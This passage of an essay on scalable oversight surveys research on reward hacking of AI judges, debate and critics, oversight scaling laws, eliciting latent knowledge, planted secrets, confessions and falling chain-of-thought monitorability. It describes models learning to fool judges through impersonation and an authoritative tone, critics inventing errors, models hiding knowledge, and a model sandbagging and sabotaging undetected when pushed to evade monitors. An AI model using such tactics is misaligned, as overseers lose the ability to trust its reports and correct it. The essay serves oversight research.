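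This can happen even if the model has no unintended goal and no plan to deceive. Suppose the reviewers of the payment service read new functions carefully but rarely look at changed default settings. A model rewarded for each approved change will come to write more changes with faulty defaults, because those are the faults the reviewers miss.

### People judging a model trained on human approval

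Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model harder for people to judge. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People are too slow to score every output in training, so automatic substitutes for human judges supplied the rewards. A pilot study had found that people ran an average of about 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the substitute judge for programs passed any that got through the two simplest tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

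| Task and source of the reward | People's verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward based on two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

People approved of the trained models' outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. On the story questions, people were wrong 58.5% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been more accurate.

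The result was widely cited, but its relevance to ordinary training is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and attribute much of the effect to major bugs. The software had cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer, and the reward model never saw the stories at all. When they fixed these problems in one of the story experiments, accuracy rose along with the reward. But they had also switched to a newer model, and accuracy didn't fall during training even when they put the missing-story problems back, so the bugs may not fully explain the effect. They didn't repeat the tests with people. Wen replied that hurried reviewers can't check long documents either.

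The human results are still informative about what happens when a reward depends on how convincing an answer sounds rather than on the evidence for it, but they are much weaker evidence that human feedback normally has this effect.

### Training a critic along with the model

An opponent that points out mistakes might make it harder for a model to earn rewards by fooling the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found early signs of this in debates about stories. As the models got better at debating, they quoted more evidence from the text, and they exploited the judge's weaknesses less than models trained for consultancy did. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of which were wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

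In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team tested this by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

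The researchers compared three sources of reward:

- In the runs without a critic, the judge read a solution and voted on it eight times. The reward was the share of votes in favour.
- In the runs with a critic, the judge also read a short critique before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
- In the run with true labels, the solver received 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives a rough upper limit on what a better judge could achieve.

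The solver and the critic were the same model with different instructions, and training in both roles changed the same weights. Each reasoned privately before writing the part that the judge could read. In runs that relied on the judge, the researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

They tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct. If the judge passes 650 of the correct ones and 60 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.74 and the average reward is 0.71. If the judge later passes 690 correct solutions and 200 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.47 but the reward rises to 0.89. The solver would appear to have improved, although it still solves only 700 problems.

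Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. The solver learned to write as if it were another participant in the exchange and to use an authoritative tone. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this impersonation. The judge's weights never changed, but its reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

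With a critic, the judge's judgements stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. Late in training, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty, but it didn't use the other tricks.

### What "45% of the gap" means

The peak accuracies were 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with one and 77.30% with true labels. Kenton and colleagues compare the gain from the critic with the gain from true labels:

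(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the weaker judge instead of the true answers, which amounted to just over two more correct answers per hundred problems.

The 45% is uncertain because both differences are small and there were only three runs without a critic, four with one and one with true labels. At the lower end of the researchers' likely range for the critic runs, 73.69%, the share would fall to about 23%. They give a 99.87% probability that the critic runs had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

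Kenton and colleagues consider stable accuracy more important than a higher peak. A developer would need the true answers to find the peak, and with those answers wouldn't need the judge. Without them, the developer would see the reward rising and keep training long after accuracy had begun to fall.

Slower training may account for some of the stability. In the critic runs, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter, and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A solver that changes more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The critic runs reached a higher accuracy than the others ever had, so the solver had not simply learned less mathematics, but a run without a critic, trained equally slowly, would be a fairer comparison.

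### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its review to fewer than fifty words, so it could no longer work through most problems by itself. The solver exploited this judge even sooner when there was no critic. A critique helped, and letting the solver reply helped more. With the reply, accuracy almost matched what the ordinary judge had achieved with a critique alone.

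The reply didn't help the ordinary judge in preliminary runs, because its judgements were already holding up. This fits Irving's idea that more exchanges let a weak judge rely on the debaters' abilities, although three turns are far fewer than his theory allows.

Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented mistakes, and the solver answered with accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had both sides' arguments. Its correlation with the truth started lower than the ordinary judge's but declined at a similar rate. A test before training would measure only the starting point, but Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more.

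### Critics exploit the judge too

A critic earns its reward when the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is wrong. In early runs with no length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour the longer text. The researchers therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think models trained this way will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

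Telling the critic to be honest didn't help for long. In most runs, it was told to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to argue against every solution.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, but found that judging got worse. Their critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The solver still became more accurate. This is possible because a solver can learn even if the judge rejects most of its solutions, as long as the judge rejects correct ones slightly less often than wrong ones. But nobody could have used the judge's verdicts to decide which solutions to trust.

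Kenton and colleagues think the difference arose because Wells's model could already solve most of its problems, which led the researchers to restrict how much it could reason. Their own runs without a word limit suggest a simpler explanation: critics exploit judges in both set-ups, and a short word limit kept this under control in one.

It is also unclear whether the critic has to keep learning. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did no better with a fixed critic than with none, and they concluded that the critic and the model it critiques must train together. They report that Gould and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on other tasks when choosing the best of many sampled outputs instead of training. A critic improved accuracy there, but optimising the critic as well added little. If a fixed critic is enough, developers can avoid training a model to win arguments against their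 judge; otherwise, they need another way to keep critics honest.

One experiment tried to reward honesty directly by rewarding the critic when it led the judge to the correct verdict on fixed solutions, including when the solution was right. The critic improved only slowly. When the researchers instead rewarded the same model for classifying the solutions itself, it learned reasonably well. The critic could therefore learn to recognise errors that it had trouble getting the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge resisted changing its verdict or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

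Two simpler changes made things worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, the solver exploited it sooner, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. When the solver had to set out its work in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly. The format seems to have made the problem harder to solve, although small steps should be easier to check, as the case for decomposition assumes.

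### When the capability gap grows

The judge in Kenton's experiment was weaker than the solver but from the same family and not far behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a game and borrowed the Elo ratings used in chess. If the overseer's rating at the game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

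1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

The formula relates a model's rating at a particular game to its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. It assumes that a model needs a minimum of general ability to play at all. Above that minimum, its rating at the game rises in a straight line until further ability makes no difference. Each game has separate lines for overseers and for the models that try to get past them.

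They tested up to 14 models on four games:

| Game | The overseer's task | Who benefited from greater general ability | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players discuss and vote to find a hidden opponent | Both sides, but the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Find a fault hidden in a program | Mainly the model hiding it | 10.0% |
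| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | The overseer | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would win by guessing. The other figures are low even though the overseers improved faster than their opponents in two of those three games. They are also extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart in general ability.

Backdoor code is the closest of the four to the payment service. Stronger models did better at it mostly because more of their hidden faults worked. The overseer was no more likely to miss a working fault when a stronger model had written it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the programs were short, and people would often have found the faults obvious.

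These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o. They were instructed to deceive but not trained to get past a particular overseer. Such training could widen the gap between model and overseer at the game without changing the model's general ability. The ratings therefore don't measure the main danger in Kenton's experiment, where the solver learned to exploit one judge.

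### Chains of overseers

The case for amplification relied on small steps, with each overseer judging a model only slightly stronger than itself. Engels and colleagues calculated when a series of small steps works better than one large step. Every step in the series has to succeed, so the series' chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that a point of general ability adds a point to the game ratings on both sides. The result then depends on how large an advantage the overseer has when both sides are equally able:

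| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | Success in one step | Best chain | Success with the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | One step | 1.0% |
| 400 points | 9.1% | Four steps | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | Five steps | 88% |

Each extra step adds another chance to fail, and it brings no benefit unless the overseer has an advantage. When that advantage is large, short steps let the overseer use it every time. Amplification, critics and debate are all attempts to create such an advantage, and these figures suggest that it would have to be large. The success rates in the four games already assume the best number of steps.

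The calculation treats the links as independent. However, an overseer that picks up a flaw at one link could pass it on when it helps train the next model, and later overseers might then fail together. The risk also returns with each generation of models. If every round of oversight has a 10% chance of permanent failure, the chance of getting through seven rounds is 48%.

### Adjusting an overseer's caution

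A weak overseer can make up for some of its weakness by being more cautious. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a way to set the amount of caution while an agent is in use. The agent scores each possible action by its own preferences, and one option is always a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score the actions too. An action's penalty is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the default. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

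agent's score − λ × penalty

A higher λ means more caution. After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − α). In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. The developer chooses α, the tolerable rate of harm, and η, which scales the adjustments. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so λ stays level when one action in twenty does harm.

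If λ is high enough, the system always chooses the default. So if the default is safe, λ can't keep rising and the long-run rate of harm can't stay above α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on software tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger agent with harmful aims close to the chosen rate. The method also stayed close to its targets in text-based games with ethical choices, where the agent still earned high rewards.

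Judging acceptability this way requires someone to find out after every action whether it did harm. That is feasible when a hidden fault soon causes a failure, but not when stolen login tokens go unnoticed for a year. The guarantee also limits only how often harm occurs, not how bad it is. In the example above, a thousand harmless actions could lower λ by 5, so an agent that behaved well for a long time would face much less caution when it finally did something harmful.

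### Making a monitor's accusations costly

Kenton's critic could be rewarded for false accusations. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a reward meant to prevent this. They train an agent and a monitor against each other, and a fixed verifier checks the monitor's reports. The monitor reads everything the agent did, including steps that the ordinary reward ignores. It gains a fixed reward c for correctly exposing deception, loses c for a false accusation or for missing real deception, and gets nothing for correctly reporting no deception. The agent receives a penalty when the verifier confirms an accusation.

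The verifier can make some mistakes without changing which report scores highest. If the agent was honest, the correct report should score 0 and a false accusation −c. Suppose the verifier's average score can be off by up to ±ε. In the worst case, the correct report scores −ε and the false accusation −c + ε, so the correct report still scores higher if ε is less than c/2. If this holds and the penalty for deception exceeds the agent's gain from it, every equilibrium of the game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor.

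In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also raised the rate of completing tasks without deception by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in an online shopping task. The gains remained when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

The limit on ε has to hold for every transcript and every report the monitor could write. An average error below c/2 isn't enough, because the monitor gets more reward by finding cases where the verifier is badly wrong. Penalising false accusations gives the monitor a better incentive than Kenton's critic had, but the verifier is still a fixed judge that both players can learn to exploit.

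### From correct answers to acceptable behaviour

Kenton and colleagues warn that mathematics may be a favourable case, because a judge can test an argument against facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. On questions of value, sound arguments may be harder to tell from merely persuasive ones. The conditions that Elasky and colleagues found for debates without training would probably apply here too. The critic would have to detect unacceptable behaviour better than the judge does, and the judge would have to be able to check the critic's objections. The leak of login tokens is easy to check, because three lines of code and a version number show it, but a plan that looks suspicious only as a whole might not fit into 150 words.

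Acceptability could be easier to judge than correctness in one way. Kenton's judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so even after a valid objection the judge might have to solve the problem itself. But proof that a change steals credentials is enough to show that the change is unacceptable, whatever else it does.

A critic rewarded for every rejection will report honest mistakes along with everything else, even though they are acceptable. Kenton's critic stopped following its instruction to raise only important errors, so the reward itself would have to depend on the standard of acceptability. The judge would also have to apply that standard when a critic presents a harmless bug as sabotage.

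Reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well, also depended on the size of the training set. It set in sooner when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, fooling the judge generalises more easily than solving the problems. Adversarial training often has only a few examples of a given failure, so the model may learn what the overseer overlooks more readily than it learns to behave acceptably.

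Finally, developers would need a way to notice when the judge fails. Kenton and colleagues could tell because they had the correct answers. When judging acceptability, developers could mix in outputs they know are bad, but these would test only for weaknesses someone had already thought of. A second judge that takes no part in training, as Google DeepMind's plan proposes, could reveal others if its errors differ enough from the first judge's.

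## What the model knows and the assistant does not report

A critic can only help a judge with the flaws that the critic reports. One reason to use a copy of the judged model as the assistant is that the copy should know everything the model knows. Hubinger relied on this when he argued that Amp(M) could judge M on inputs nobody can produce. In this sense, a model knows a fact if its behaviour depends on that fact. A chess program that gives up a pawn to gain time acts as though it knows roughly what a pawn is worth. But a model can act on a fact without mentioning it when asked.

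### When the overseer sees only the finished work

Paul Christiano gives the example of plagiarism. Suppose developers reward a model for writing original stories, and it copies the plot of an obscure novel in its training data. To discover this, an overseer who sees only the story would have to compare it with everything the model has read, while the model only had to remember one book. A cleverer overseer would have much the same difficulty, because the evidence isn't in the story. Christiano calls the problem of giving an overseer enough information to judge such cases "informed oversight".

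A copy of M has the same memory of the novel and might recognise the plot. But it starts from the finished story and doesn't repeat the steps M took to write it, so it may never recall what M drew on.

Sometimes the model can easily prove that its work is good. In an example from Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a model fills in part of a Sudoku grid. Even an overseer who is better at Sudoku may not know whether that part fits any complete solution, but the model can prove that it does by showing the whole grid. In another example, the overseer wants to reject pictures of cats that contain hidden messages. A model that has hidden a message can prove it by extracting the message, but there is no short proof that a picture has no hidden message. The overseer needs the evidence against the picture, and a model rewarded for accepted pictures has no incentive to supply it. The stolen login tokens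 in the payment service present the same problem.

According to a comment on the Arbital page, a model that is rewarded for reporting evidence against its own work, and that also chooses what to produce, would choose work with a lot to report.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders suggests making the penalty larger when detection is less likely. If the overseer compares each story with one book picked at random from a list of a million, the penalty for copying must be more than a million times the gain. This works only if the list is sure to include the copied book and the model responds correctly to a penalty it will hardly ever receive. Even a model that copied a listed book in every story would have less than a 10% chance of being penalised even once in 100,000 training steps.

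The overseer could also reject everything it doesn't understand. Christiano thinks this would sacrifice too much, because a model trained on past results can often predict that an action will work when the overseer can't. Rewarding actions whose results merely look good is competitive but unsafe. For example, if developers reward a model whenever a detector reports no attack on their network, the model may learn to mislead the detector.

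### Trusting the overseer over the model

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define how much an overseer would have to know, a standard he calls ascription universality. An overseer meets it if we would trust the overseer's beliefs over any beliefs we could attribute to the model, even after learning both. We learn the overseer's beliefs by asking it. We can attribute beliefs to the model by any reasonable method, such as taking its answers at face value or working out which beliefs would explain its actions.

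Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a code change leaks login tokens at 1%, but the model's behaviour makes sense only if the chance is 60%. If learning this would make us raise our own estimate above 1%, the overseer fails the standard. In symbols, let E stand for our expectations, E_A for the overseer's, and Φ for anything we learn about the overseer's and the model's beliefs. For every quantity X, we need

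E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

If an overseer meets this standard, we don't expect the model to trick it, though we could be wrong. Christiano notes that the result also depends on who applies the standard, since engineers may trust an overseer that lacks something a user knows. The "impoverished" overseers that Wei Dai criticised have a similar problem, because anyone who knows something such an overseer can't use would sometimes trust themselves over it.

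The standard is also demanding because a model may represent the world very differently from people. Suppose a program makes good predictions by simulating every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking. We could attribute detailed beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program, and an overseer would have to work out which atoms make up Alice in order to match those beliefs. Christiano suggested searching for hypotheses that connect the atoms to the people and keeping those that explain known facts. He also listed practical overseers that might meet the standard, including debaters trained jointly with the model, and amplification combined with tools for examining the model's internals, but he thought none of them was plausible without some additional mechanism.

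Hubinger thought the standard was stronger than relaxed adversarial training needs, because Amp(M) only has to be trustworthy on questions that bear on oversight. But most of those questions are about M itself, such as what it would do if a certain condition held, so he concluded that Amp(M) must know more about M than M does.

Adding copies of M doesn't achieve this. A model may be unable to describe its own workings, just as a person can't describe how their neurons produce a decision. Amp(M) therefore needs a way to inspect M's internal workings. Hubinger discusses tools for inspecting a trained model, training that rewards a model for being easy to inspect, and designs that keep different functions in separate parts. He thought his scheme had little chance of working without such a method.

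### The vault and its two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to disclose what it knows. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system looks for actions that lead to footage they approve of.

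Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. A sequence might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. The predicted footage would show nothing wrong. But the predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly without taking the tampering into account, so in that sense it has information about the tampering.

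The researchers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would answer all of those questions correctly:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and expresses it in human terms.
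- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The human simulator and the direct translator differ only when a person would be fooled, which is when the overseer needs the reporter most. Mistakes in the training labels would make training favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 scenes and get 50 wrong, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a direct translator that is always right matches 9,950.

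The human simulator gives the answers that training rewarded. It needn't have a bad aim or care what happens to the diamond. An assistant that conceals things on purpose is a separate problem. A human simulator could read the change to the payment service, predict that a reviewer would find it harmless, and call it harmless, even though M used its knowledge of the leak when writing the code. Asking a hundred copies wouldn't help, because they would all predict the same reviewer's judgement.

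### Helping people understand more

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work in the worst case. For each proposal, they tried to describe a consistent situation in which training could produce a bad reporter. Such a counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

Their simplest attempt to improve the labels puts a trusted person in control of the vault. This operator tries to fool other people and then records what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong, while one that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses, gets it right. Even the more thorough reporter would miss an attack based on a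 fact about transistors that no person knows.

The next strategy uses AI assistants to teach people such facts. The assistants propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so the operator can create and label scenes that nobody would have understood before. Christiano and colleagues assume amplification, debate or a similar method has already made these assistants honest and as helpful as their abilities allow.

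The counterexample is that acquiring knowledge by training a predictor may take much less computation than teaching that knowledge to people. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. Developers with only a little more computation than the predictor required might then run out before people understand everything it has learned. A reporter could give the answers that the best-informed people would give, pass every test they can devise, and still miss tampering that relies on the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

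Imitative generalization, a more speculative method, is meant to close this gap. It searches directly for changes to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the footage best. People then adopt the best changes found and use them to label scenes. The search can cover anything the predictor could have learned with the same amount of computation, including facts people would never have discovered themselves.

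But the description of the world that best predicts the footage might contain only atoms, or something stranger that people have no words for, rather than diamonds and robbers. Someone using it could predict every frame and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They hope people could learn to recognise the right translation into human concepts, much as people given the source code of their own universe might eventually find themselves in it, though they couldn't say how people would know that a translation was correct.

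The researchers also tried to make training favour the direct translator even when both reporters answer equally well. One proposal penalises computation, because the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world. This works only if that reasoning takes more computation than the translation, which may not be true for a very large predictor. The researchers considered this proposal more promising than their earlier ideas but did not settle whether it would work.

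A later proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one with a safe diamond and one with a stolen diamond and a hacked camera. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, so training can reward reporters whose answers differ. But the answers could differ because of a detail unrelated to the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes another approach, which looks for cases where the model predicts a diamond on camera for a different reason than usual.

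Christiano and colleagues concluded that amplification and debate would leave this problem unsolved even if they otherwise worked. How much this matters to an overseer depends on the output. The leak of login tokens involves only functions, buffers and addresses, which programmers already understand, so an assistant that predicts what a well-informed reviewer would say may be good enough. The problem is more worrying when a model's reasons for an action can't be explained briefly in human terms.

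### Getting planted secrets out of a model

Researchers can test disclosure by planting a fact in a model and training the model to deny knowing it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did this with three kinds of secret. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various tools. The last column shows how well the best tools worked when someone had asked for the secret directly.

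| Secret | How the model used it | Size of model and auditor (parameters) | Auditor's guesses | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular word | Gave hints about it | 9 billion and 4 billion | One | Largely ineffective |
| An instruction in coded text | Followed it | 70 billion and 8 billion | Five | Over 90% success |
| The user's gender | Gave advice that fitted it | 9 billion and 4 billion | One, from two options | Over 90% success |

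The most successful methods had the model continue a piece of text instead of answering a question as an assistant, and involved no inspection of its internals. The training to keep the secret mostly failed to carry over to text continuation. Combining several methods also notably improved the results for the secret word.

Other methods translated the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into words or descriptions for the auditor. These helped considerably when the model was answering ordinary questions that drew on the secret. The same readings taken from the model before it was trained on the secret generally did not help and sometimes misled the auditor.

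Reading activations helped less when someone asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without retrieving the secret, so the readings often contained no trace of it. Similarly, in informed oversight, M may have used a fact while writing an output, but a copy of M asked to review that output may never activate the fact. The overseer would do better to examine M's activations recorded while it wrote the output.

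An earlier version of the experiment made this kind of reading seem more effective than it was. The researchers had trained two of the models without any unrelated text, so the models' activations were always skewed towards the secret. When the researchers later added ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones, the method's advantage shrank.

The experiment was easier than an overseer's real task because each auditor knew what sort of secret to look for. The secrets were also ordinary human ideas, so nobody had to translate an unfamiliar concept. The models withheld facts because the researchers had trained them to, whereas a human simulator fails to report a fact because it answers as a person would. The results are encouraging about getting past a refusal, but they don't show that training can produce a direct translator.

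### Rewarding honest self-reports

Developers can also reward a model for reporting its own misbehaviour. In the method from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, a model first gives its main answer, which training scores as usual. It then writes a confession, a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. The confession earns a reward only for honesty and never lowers the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for the admission.

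In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this training to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in (quoted in Willison, 2026). They hypothesise that it leads to honest confessions. Honest reports of good and bad behaviour should earn the same reward, so the method avoids Arbital's problem of rewarding a model for producing work with more to report.

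The ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how researchers trained GPT-5 with reinforcement learning on various tasks. For 25% of the time, they trained the model's reports on its own compliance instead of its task performance. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

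The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of the violations unreported, compared with about 7% if it broke them in 60% of cases. The training may also have made only a small difference. According to the abstract of the researchers' paper, reproduced in FeedBagel's *Training Large Language Models for Honesty Through Self-Reported Confessions*, the model often confessed honestly when its main answer was dishonest, and this honesty improved "modestly" with training.

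The abstract also says that the method depends on admitting misbehaviour being the easiest way to earn the confession reward, so whoever scores the confession must be able to tell whether it is honest. If neither people nor their assistants could discover that a code change leaks tokens, "I followed all my instructions" would get the same score as a truthful confession. The confession is then another reporter, and training can't distinguish a reporter that translates what the model knows from one that predicts what the judge will believe.

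A model also can't confess to something it doesn't know. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* reports that confessions failed most often because the model was confused, for example by ambiguous instructions, rather than deceptive. A model that believes a false statement will honestly report that it told the truth. This matters less for acceptability than for correctness, because honest mistakes are acceptable. But if a model doesn't realise that its change leaks tokens, the change can still harm customers, and the model's confession won't reveal the leak.

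In another experiment on self-reports, Wang and colleagues trained a model to report honestly, then gave it five kinds of test that differed from its training. Its average rate of honest reporting rose from 27% to 52%. A review of this research found that such training works only if it includes situations in which the model would otherwise have been dishonest. Developers therefore have to find some of the model's lies before they can train it to stop. They can do this where they know the truth, but must hope that the honesty extends to questions where they don't.

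### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought gives overseers some of the information they lack when they see only a finished work. If a model copies a novel's plot, it may mention the novel in its reasoning, where a monitor could find and report it. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

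OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and acknowledged that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour appears in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's report of a "substantial decrease" for outputs of most lengths.

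OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast reports scores for this ability of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on capability tests undetected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

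Falling monitorability makes that last figure harder to interpret. If two models misbehave equally often but a monitor recognises half as many cases in the second, the second receives half as many flags. OpenAI's other tests found Astra better behaved, so missed cases may not explain the whole difference. But to the extent that flags depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, a drop in flags can't show whether the model has become safer or harder to read. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

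Astra uses a looped architecture, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text, so more of its work can happen where nobody can read it. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until people couldn't follow the models' reasoning at all.

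### Training on what the tools reveal

Better tools for seeing inside a model would help an overseer, but using these tools in training could make them less reliable. In his 2018 essay on worst-case performance, Christiano warned that developers who repeatedly train away the failures they can see may be left with the ones they don't understand. If transparency tools revealed even one potentially catastrophic failure, he thought it would be better for developers to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project than to fix the failure and continue, unless they had great confidence in their methods.

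Suppose 100 training runs produce ten models with a dangerous flaw, and a tool detects the flaw in eight of them. If the developers discard those eight, two of the remaining 92 models are flawed, or about 2%. If they instead train the eight until the tool no longer detects the flaw, but only half of them actually lose it, six of the 100 models are flawed and the tool detects none of them.

Hubinger's scheme uses the overseer's findings in training. When a reader objected that this could teach a model to look acceptable, Hubinger agreed that it was one of the main concerns. But the penalty is meant to act before any deception starts, so he regarded the problem as ordinary overfitting, in which training exploits flaws in the signal without the model trying to deceive anyone. He thought it could be solved.

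## When the assistant shares the model's unintended goals

A human simulator calls the change to the payment service harmless because a human reviewer would think so. A copy of M, the model that wrote the change, might call it harmless because it shares an unintended goal with M. Suppose training has left M with the goal of collecting login tokens. The copy reviewing the code has the same weights, so it presumably has the same goal.

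### Asking a model to report itself

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger calls this the recursion problem: how can developers stop Amp(M) from behaving unacceptably if M does? He separates it from the oversight problem, which is how an acceptable Amp(M) can make an unacceptable M acceptable. His four conditions for the judge address the oversight problem and assume the recursion problem is solved. That is a large assumption, because Amp(M) is both adversary and judge, and calls M in both roles.

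Amp(M) includes a person, and Hubinger expects people to be critical, at least at first, to keeping Amp(M) better behaved and more capable than M. But the person relies on copies of M for everything the person can't check. In the review of the forty functions, an honest copy left the request headers out of its summary. A copy with the goal of stealing the tokens could give the same summary, and the person would approve the change either way.

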